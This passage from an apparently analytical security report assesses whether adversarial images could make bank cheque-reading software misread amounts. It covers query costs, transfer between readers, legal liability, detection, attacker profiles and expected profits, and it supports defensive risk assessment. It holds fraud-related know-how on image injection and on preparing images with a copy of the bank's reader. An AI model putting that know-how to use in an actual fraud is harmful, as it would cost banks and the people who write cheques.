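| Comparison of figures, words and typed amount | Applies | Applies |
| Checks on the phone and the app | Normally no obstacle | May reveal the tampering |

An attacker who has the bank's app and can see the image it sends can predict the stages in the middle of the table. Processing on the bank's server is harder to copy. Injection therefore requires access to software rather than physical precision.

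### Ten thousand deposits under one name

The average successful high-confidence attack in 2020 took 10,372 queries. On a private copy of the reader that handles one query a second, this takes just under three hours. Through a bank's app, where every query is a deposit, it would take about 28 years at one deposit a day. Spreading the attempts over 100 accounts would cut this to 104 days, but the bank would receive more than 10,000 images of plainly the same cheque.

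Even 28 years is too low an estimate, because it assumes that the attacker sees the confidence scores that guide SCAR after each deposit, and banks do not give customers those scores.

Searching by making live deposits is therefore impractical, so the attacker has to prepare the image elsewhere. The researchers in 2020 did this on a licensed copy. An attacker with leaked software would avoid the supplier's charges and any monitoring on its servers, but the software might be an old version or lack the bank's settings. None of the fraud cases described earlier involved a copy of a bank's reader.

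The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops the attack on an imitation of the bank's reader. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the standard method, which is to train a substitute model on the target's outputs. Collecting those outputs from a bank would again require deposits. Honest deposits would reveal very little about the reader's errors, which the attacker needs to learn, because the bank usually returns the amount that the depositor already knows.

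An outsider could train a substitute reader on public handwriting samples without contacting the bank. It might read amounts well, but it would not necessarily make the same mistakes as the bank's reader.

### How well attacks transfer between readers

There is little evidence on whether attacks transfer from one text reader to another, and most of it is discouraging for an attacker. Song and Shmatikov's altered words did not fool other readers, although some of Chen and Xu's watermarks fooled a reader they were not designed to attack.

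In 2026 tests by Han and colleagues, adversarial watermarks caused 11 to 42 percentage points more wrong answers than ordinary watermarks on related models, but only 3 to 6 points more on unrelated models.

None of these tests measured whether an attack can transfer to two models at once and make both read the same wrong amount, as a cheque attack must. Sun and colleagues say that transfer is unreliable for specialised document readers and that training a substitute model would require a large labelled dataset, but they did not test either claim.

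Results on other kinds of image are more favourable to attackers. Kurakin and colleagues showed that some of their printed pictures also fooled a phone app that used a different model, though this was a demonstration, not a measured test. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that altered traffic signs, printed on A4 paper and photographed from several distances and angles, fooled models other than the one used to design them, though less often than the digital versions did.

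Researchers with licences for two commercial cheque readers could measure transfer between them, or between two versions of the same product, without depositing anything.

### How the checks combine

Suppose the payee of the $401 cheque has an altered image that his own copy of the software reads as 701 in both figures and words. The probabilities below are invented to show how the remaining steps combine. Those for the reading steps are conditional on the altered marks having survived.

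| Step at the bank | Illustrative probability | Existing measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The marks survive capture and processing | 50% | None for cheques; results for ballots and photographs vary widely |
| The reader returns 701 for the figures | 40% | None on a second cheque reader |
| The reader returns 701 for the words | 30% | None on a second cheque reader |
| The typed amount agrees | 95% | No rate, but the payee chooses what to type |
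| The deposit escapes review | 80% | Three forged cheques out of three in 2014; no adversarial ones |

If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.046, or about one in 22.

No single step is a strong defence, but together the steps stop more than 95 per cent of attempts. The measured success rate from 2020, 19 cheques out of 111, belongs before the first row because it covers only how often an attacker can produce a suitable image on his own copy, not what happens to that image at a bank.

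The steps are unlikely to be independent, however. The two readings probably depend on whether the bank runs the same version of the software as the payee. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that it does. With the same version, the figures transfer 85 per cent of the time and the words 60 per cent. With a different version, each transfers 10 per cent of the time. The averages are still 40 and 30 per cent, but the chance that both transfer is

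0.40 × 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.21,

compared with 0.12 if they were independent. The overall chance of success rises from 4.6 to 8.0 per cent, although every probability in the table is unchanged.

The same dependence makes later attempts more dangerous once one has succeeded. The payee can then be about 97 per cent sure that his copy matches the bank's, and if nothing else changes, a second altered cheque has about a 19 per cent chance of success. A bank that estimated its risk from the first attempt alone would miss this increase, which a supplier could largely reverse by issuing a new version.

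Other links between the steps reduce the attacker's chance of success. Enlarging the marks to raise their survival rate to 80 per cent may also make them easier to notice. Suppose this halves the chance of escaping review, from 80 to 40 per cent. If the two readings are again independent, the overall chance of success falls from 4.6 to 3.6 per cent.

A bank and its supplier could replace most of these invented numbers with measurements by sending altered cheques through their own app and a test copy of the reader. If they sent 1,000 cheques and the true success rate were 4.6 per cent, about 46 would get through, and they could estimate the rate to within roughly 1.3 percentage points.

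## Which attackers could profit from a misread amount

Suppose the $401 cheque gets through every step and the bank credits the payee with $701. He then has $300 that does not belong to him, in an account under his own name. To profit, he has to move the money before anyone notices and avoid paying it back.

### Who owes what after a misreading

American states base their cheque law on a model statute, the Uniform Commercial Code. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-114*, "words prevail over numbers" if a cheque shows two different amounts. A forger who changes only the figures from 401 to 701 therefore still has a cheque for $401. An adversarial example creates no such conflict, because a person reads 401 in both the figures and the words.

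The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-407* defines an alteration as an unauthorised change that purports to modify someone's obligation. A payee who fraudulently changes a cheque from $401 to $701 may also lose his right to the original $401. A bank that paid the altered cheque in good faith can still charge the writer $401, but no more.

Flipping pixels leaves the visible amount at $401, so a court might decide that the payee had not altered the cheque. He would then keep his claim to the $401 even after the bank discovered what he had done, which gives this attack a small legal advantage over forgery. Deliberately obtaining the extra $300 would still be fraud.

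The payee's bank records the amount for the other banks, a step called encoding, and under section 4-209 of the code it guarantees that the amount is right. The official comment printed with New Mexico Statutes' *Section 55-4-209* (2018) describes a $2,500 cheque encoded as $25,000. The paying bank can take only $2,500 from the writer's account, but it can recover the rest from the payee's bank without first pursuing the payee. On the $401 cheque, the payee's bank would owe the paying bank $300 and would have to get it back from the payee.

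| What happened | What the writer owes | Who bears the loss if the payee has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Software misreads $401 as $701 | $401 | The payee's bank |
| A forger changes $401 to $701 | At most $401 | Usually the payee's bank |
| A forger makes a counterfeit cheque | Nothing | Usually the paying bank |

Banks sometimes disagree about whether a bad cheque was altered or counterfeit, and they may have only an image to go by. In such disputes, a federal rule presumes the cheque was altered, which favours the paying bank. According to Check Image Central's *Regulation CC*, the presumption applies only between banks, and the other bank can overcome it with stronger evidence.

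The result is similar in Britain, where words also prevail over figures under the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, and regulations from 2018 require the payee's bank to compensate people who lose money through the electronic presentation of a cheque. However, a British payee can normally withdraw the money by the end of the next working day, and his bank cannot take it back if the cheque later goes unpaid, unless he knowingly took part in a fraud. A dishonest payee may therefore get the money sooner than in the United States, but he has no right to keep it.

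### How a misreading comes to light

The paying bank receives the cheque image with an encoded amount of $701 and can read the image again with its own software. A reader from a different supplier may well return 401 and expose the error, but the product that made the error may repeat it.

Many companies also use positive pay, in which the company sends its bank a list of the number and amount of each cheque it has issued, and the bank queries any cheque that differs from the list. A $401 cheque presented for $701 fails this comparison however convincing the image is. Positive pay catches a changed payee, the most common alteration on stolen cheques, only if the list includes names, so it protects better against a misread amount. Individuals rarely have the service, so a misread personal cheque may go unnoticed until the writer looks at their statement.

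The payee's bank can delay access to the money in the meantime. US federal rules (eCFR) allow longer holds in certain cases, such as when the bank has reason to doubt it can collect on the cheque. The bank must give the depositor written notice of the reason. An extension of one to six business days, depending on the type of cheque, counts as reasonable, and the bank has to justify anything longer.

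These holds mainly protect against cheques that bounce. A misread cheque usually clears, because most writers have an extra $300 in their account, so a hold helps only if the writer complains before the hold ends. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would let banks hold suspicious cheques for longer while they investigate (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks*, 2026), but it would do little against a cheque that nobody suspects.

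Banks can correct the amount long after the hold ends. They have six months to do so through the Federal Reserve and generally three years to bring a claim under the code, according to BankersOnline's *Time Limitation on Correcting Encoding Errors?* (2013). A payee who stays at the same bank under his own name could therefore have to repay the $300 years later.

### Five attackers

The table applies the five parts of a threat model to five people who might want to interfere with the reading of an amount.

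| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Means | Attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositor of a genuine cheque | Both readings too high by the same amount | A copy of the bank's reader | An injected image | One deposit per cheque | The added amount, until someone reverses it |
| Writer of a cheque | Both readings too low by the same amount | A copy of the payee's bank's reader | Marks on the paper | One deposit per cheque | Time before the rest falls due |
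| Holder of stolen cheques | A correct reading of a forged cheque | None | Altered or copied cheques | Limited by cheques and accounts | Up to the full value of each cheque |
| Insider at a bank or supplier | Readings too high on accomplices' cheques | Possibly the full model | Access to the software | Unlimited in private | A share of the accomplices' takings |
| Saboteur | Low confidence or conflicting readings | Little or none | Any cheque he can deposit | Limited by cheques and accounts | None directly |

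The depositor could forge the higher amount in the image, as researchers did in the 2014 test of banking apps, but a misreading gives him an excuse that forgery does not. If the software reads a $401 cheque as $701 and the person who wrote it complains, the image still shows $401, and the depositor can blame the bank's software. The excuse is weak after a mobile deposit, because he would normally have typed $701 himself. If he types $401 instead, the mismatch with the software's reading is likely to bring in a clerk. At a cash machine he may only have to confirm the amount the machine has read, which is easier to pass off as carelessness. However, the machine scans the paper cheque, so he cannot inject an image.

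The writer of a cheque for $701 who wants a debit of $401 has a harder task. The payee normally takes the photograph, so the writer's marks must be on the paper and still work when photographed, and an honest payee types the correct amount. The payee will also notice if his account is $300 short. Even if the attack works, the writer still owes $701. He gains a delay, and an apparent bank error is a better excuse for late payment than a bounced cheque.

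Delaying payment of a large cheque can be valuable, as the Alabama case *Troy Bank and Trust Company v. The Citizens Bank* (FindLaw) shows. In December 2009 one property company wrote another a cheque for $100,000, and the payee's bank encoded it as $1,000. The writer's account held $199,083.39 at the time. The payee's bank found the error five weeks later and collected the missing $99,000 from the writer's bank through the Federal Reserve, but by then the writer had almost emptied the account. The writer's bank was $98,436.43 short and sued.

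In 2014 the state's Supreme Court held the payee's bank liable for the loss because it had encoded the wrong amount. The court found no earlier US case applying this part of the code. It treated the encoding as an ordinary mistake and did not suggest that the cheque's writer had caused it. Even so, a writer who could cause such an error could withdraw the money and leave the two banks to dispute the loss.

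To use a stolen cheque, a thief has to change the payee, copy the cheque or pose as its owner, and an invisible change to the amount would hide none of these. The change could even make detection more likely, because positive pay might miss an altered payee but would catch a wrong amount. The thief would gain more from fooling the software that checks for forged signatures and altered payees. The cheque's writer or intended payee will eventually notice the theft either way.

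What an insider could gain from a misread amount depends on where he works. A bank employee who can key in or correct amounts can change $401 to $701 directly, so a misreading would only help him blame the machine. Someone at a software supplier usually cannot alter payments, but he may have the full model, unlimited queries and advance notice of updates. He could prepare images for accomplices at every bank that uses the product. The accomplices would still have to deposit the cheques under some name, and repeated errors favouring a few accounts would point to them. His employer might also notice thousands of unexplained queries on near-identical cheques.

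The saboteur has the easiest technical task. He does not need the figures and words to produce the same wrong amount, because any disagreement between them sends the cheque to a clerk. But bad handwriting does the same without software, so an adversarial image is useful only if the bank would refuse a badly written cheque or suspect the customer. He would also add little to the clerks' work. At a bank that processes a million cheques a day and already sends 15 per cent to clerks, a saboteur who deposited ten cheques a day through each of 100 accounts would add 1,000 to a queue of 150,000. The bank could close the accounts long before its clerks fell behind.

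### A $300 misreading against a stolen cheque

A simple model of the profit from one cheque is

expected gain = chance that the bank pays × share kept × amount at stake − cost of preparation.

This calculation assumes that a misreading leads to payment 8 per cent of the time, the higher of the two invented estimates in the previous section, and that the payee keeps the money in half of those cases. A high-confidence success in 2020 took 10,372 queries, which would cost $104 at one cent each. The researchers called their queries expensive but gave no price, so one cent may be far too low. The calculation also leaves out the cost of buying the software and of searches on cheques where the attack fails.

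This example assumes a stolen cheque worth $13,000, about the average in the Utah case described earlier. The thief pays $200 for it and gives half the proceeds to the person who lends the bank account. The chance of payment is the chance that both the deposit and the withdrawal succeed.

| Fraud | Chance that the bank pays | Share kept | Amount at stake | Preparation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
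| $401 misread as $701, paid queries | 8% | 50% | $300 | $104 | −$92 |
| The same with a free copy of the reader | 8% | 50% | $300 | $0 | $12 |
| The same if it always works and nobody reverses it | 100% | 100% | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| $401 forged as $701 in the image | 80% | 50% | $300 | $0 | $120 |
| $40,100 misread as $70,100, free copy | 8% | 50% | $30,000 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Altered stolen cheque, low success | 5% | 50% | $13,000 | $200 | $125 |
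| Altered stolen cheque, moderate success | 20% | 50% | $13,000 | $200 | $1,100 |

Even a perfect misreading of the $401 cheque earns only $300. The stolen cheque earns more on average if it succeeds more than about one time in 13. Many payees have no access to stolen cheques, so forging the same cheque is a better comparison for them. On these assumptions, forgery earns ten times as much as a misreading, because the software reads a forged amount correctly.

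The size of the cheque matters more than any other assumption. A genuine $40,100 cheque misread as $70,100 would earn the attacker slightly more than the stolen cheque at the same odds of success. The odds would probably be worse, though, because banks have more reason to review large deposits, and a company that writes such cheques is more likely to use positive pay and to notice a missing $30,000.

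Fear of prison also changes the comparison. Suppose a thief counts a conviction as a $50,000 loss, and stealing a cheque carries a 1 per cent chance of conviction. His expected gain from the stolen cheque falls from $1,100 to $600. If the misreading carries a tenth of that risk, its expected gain falls by $50, from a $12 gain to a $38 loss. The perfect misreading would still be worth $250, but that would beat the stolen cheque only if the cheque carried more than a 1.7 per cent chance of conviction.

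### Why attackers may not need an invisible change

Goodfellow, who helped to introduce FGSM, later co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique of the research that followed. The paper classifies attackers by what they can submit. The most restricted attackers are given an image and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect when comparing it with the original. Others may change anything that leaves the content intact, or submit any image that does not look suspicious. The least restricted have no limits. The researchers looked for a real system whose attackers would need to limit themselves to changes nobody could detect, and found no convincing example.

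Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is a stop sign. Earlier research had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a car's software misread one, but a person who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. On cheques, they observe that fraud already happens without fooling any model. They add that a teller who compares the cheque's image with the payment will reverse the payment sooner if the two differ, so a conventional forgery may be more attractive. The $401 cheque fits this argument, because anyone who checks its image can see that the $701 payment was wrong. The image of a forged cheque matches the payment, so the writer needs other evidence to dispute it.

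The same reasoning suggests that tests with tiny changes underestimate some attackers. Nobody at the bank has seen the original $401 cheque, so the payee does not have to match it pixel for pixel. He can thicken strokes or add a stray pen line, as long as the result still looks like an ordinary cheque for $401. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across MNIST digits and fooled Mądry's robustly trained network after a median of six queries, without access to its internals. A cheque thief needs a particular error in two places, which is much harder, but he does not have to keep to the limit on flipped pixels that the researchers chose for the 2020 attack.

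An attacker may not need to change the image at all. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes for a mistake. A business that receives thousands of cheques could run them through its own copy of the reader and look for any that the software reads too high. Those images would contain no altered pixels for a bank to find. The business would still have to enter the wrong amount on each deposit, and useful errors would probably be rare.

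For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its detector had been unsure. Most were unlike the pages in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

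They also argue that an attacker has to beat a whole system, not just the model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on repeated queries. The filter also delays its response, so spammers have difficulty working out which change helped. A bank that accepts a deposit and corrects it a week later gives an attacker similarly poor feedback.

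Apruzzese and colleagues recommend measuring an attack by everything it requires, including human work. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The 10,372 queries in the cheque attack take little computer time, but that count likewise leaves out the work of obtaining the software and getting past the app.

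The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, does not rule out an attack on cheques, since SCAR computes no gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that malware attackers could similarly pick changes at random and keep the best. The evidence that real attackers do not use gradients is also limited. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports no concrete evidence of gradients in real attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it did not make a new search. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who concede that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

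### Deniability, scale and AI agents

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a change nobody notices may give an attacker better deniability or let him use the attack for longer. This is valuable to a payee who intends to keep his account. It matters much less to the thieves prosecuted in 2026, who used other people's accounts or false identities and needed only a few days to move the money before the bank reacted. Deniability also weakens with repetition, because a second or third error in the same person's favour is much harder to explain than the first.

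Scale is a stronger reason for concern. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, argues that attacks on machine learning could scale better than breaking into computers one at a time. Many banks buy their readers from the same few suppliers, so a weakness in one product could affect every bank that uses it. But the 2020 attack needs a new search for each handwritten cheque, and each altered image needs its own deposit. In the 2026 watermark tests on document readers, attacks also transferred poorly between unrelated models. Machine-printed cheques are a better target for repeated attacks, because a company prints the same digits in the same font every time. No one has published a test of whether one alteration can be reused across such cheques.

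AI agents weaken the argument that these attacks take too much skill. The published steps of SCAR fit on less than a page, and in 2026 a coding agent can turn them into a working program. An agent could also run the search on hundreds of cheques without supervision. This lowers the cost of labour, which Apruzzese and colleagues rightly include in the cost of an attack, but the attacker still needs the bank's reader, a genuine cheque and an account. An agent would make the greatest difference if it helped someone steal the reader software from a supplier.

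Agents can also do most of the manual work that forgers had to put into each image in 2014. If agents make both methods nearly effortless, the forger still has the advantage that the bank's software reads his cheque correctly. The thieves prosecuted in 2026 also put their effort into getting stolen cheques and finding accounts to pay them into, which suggests that a lack of technical skill was not what held them back.

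Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, agree that most companies face little danger from adversarial examples, but they name banks and suppliers of models among the exceptions. They warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in. This has not happened with cheques. In a 2026 Federal Reserve survey reported by PYMNTS, 31 per cent of financial institutions had lost money to cheque fraud, so ordinary methods still work. Some defences against ordinary fraud also help against misread amounts. Positive pay catches a wrong amount whatever its cause, and security checks on the phone make image injection harder.

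Raff and colleagues also give a formula for deciding whether a more robust model is worth having. If every error costs the same and training costs nothing extra, the model may lose at most

A × p

in accuracy, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. The formula generously assumes that the robust model stops every attack it would otherwise have read correctly. For a reader that is 95 per cent accurate and faces one attack per million cheques, the limit is just under one extra error per million. If a successful attack costs a bank 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 95 per million. Robust training often costs more accuracy than that, so a bank would probably do better to compare the amount with a second, unrelated reader.

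### The threats in order of plausibility

There are no recorded cases of such an attack, so the order below is a judgement about who could cause a misreading and would have a reason to prefer it to simpler fraud. The most common type of cheque criminal comes last because he gains least from an error in the amount.

| Rank | Attacker | Main reason for the rank | Would move up if | Would move down if |
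|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insider at a supplier, with accomplices | Has the software and can reuse his work at many banks | Many banks ran the same version | Suppliers monitored queries and gave banks different versions |
| 2 | Depositor of a genuine cheque | Gains directly, but lacks the software and uses his own name | A commercial reader leaked, or attacks transferred well between readers | Banks checked each amount with an unrelated reader |
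| 3 | Saboteur | Needs only a disagreement, but bad handwriting also works | One printed pattern made cheques from many accounts unreadable | Banks limited deposits from accounts with repeated rejects |
| 4 | Writer of a cheque | Still owes the full amount and depends on the payee's photograph | Banks stopped asking payees to type the amount | Banks found wrongly encoded amounts within a day |
| 5 | Holder of stolen cheques | Usually needs a correct reading | Banks became good at spotting visibly raised amounts, and only small cheques were left to steal | More companies used positive pay |
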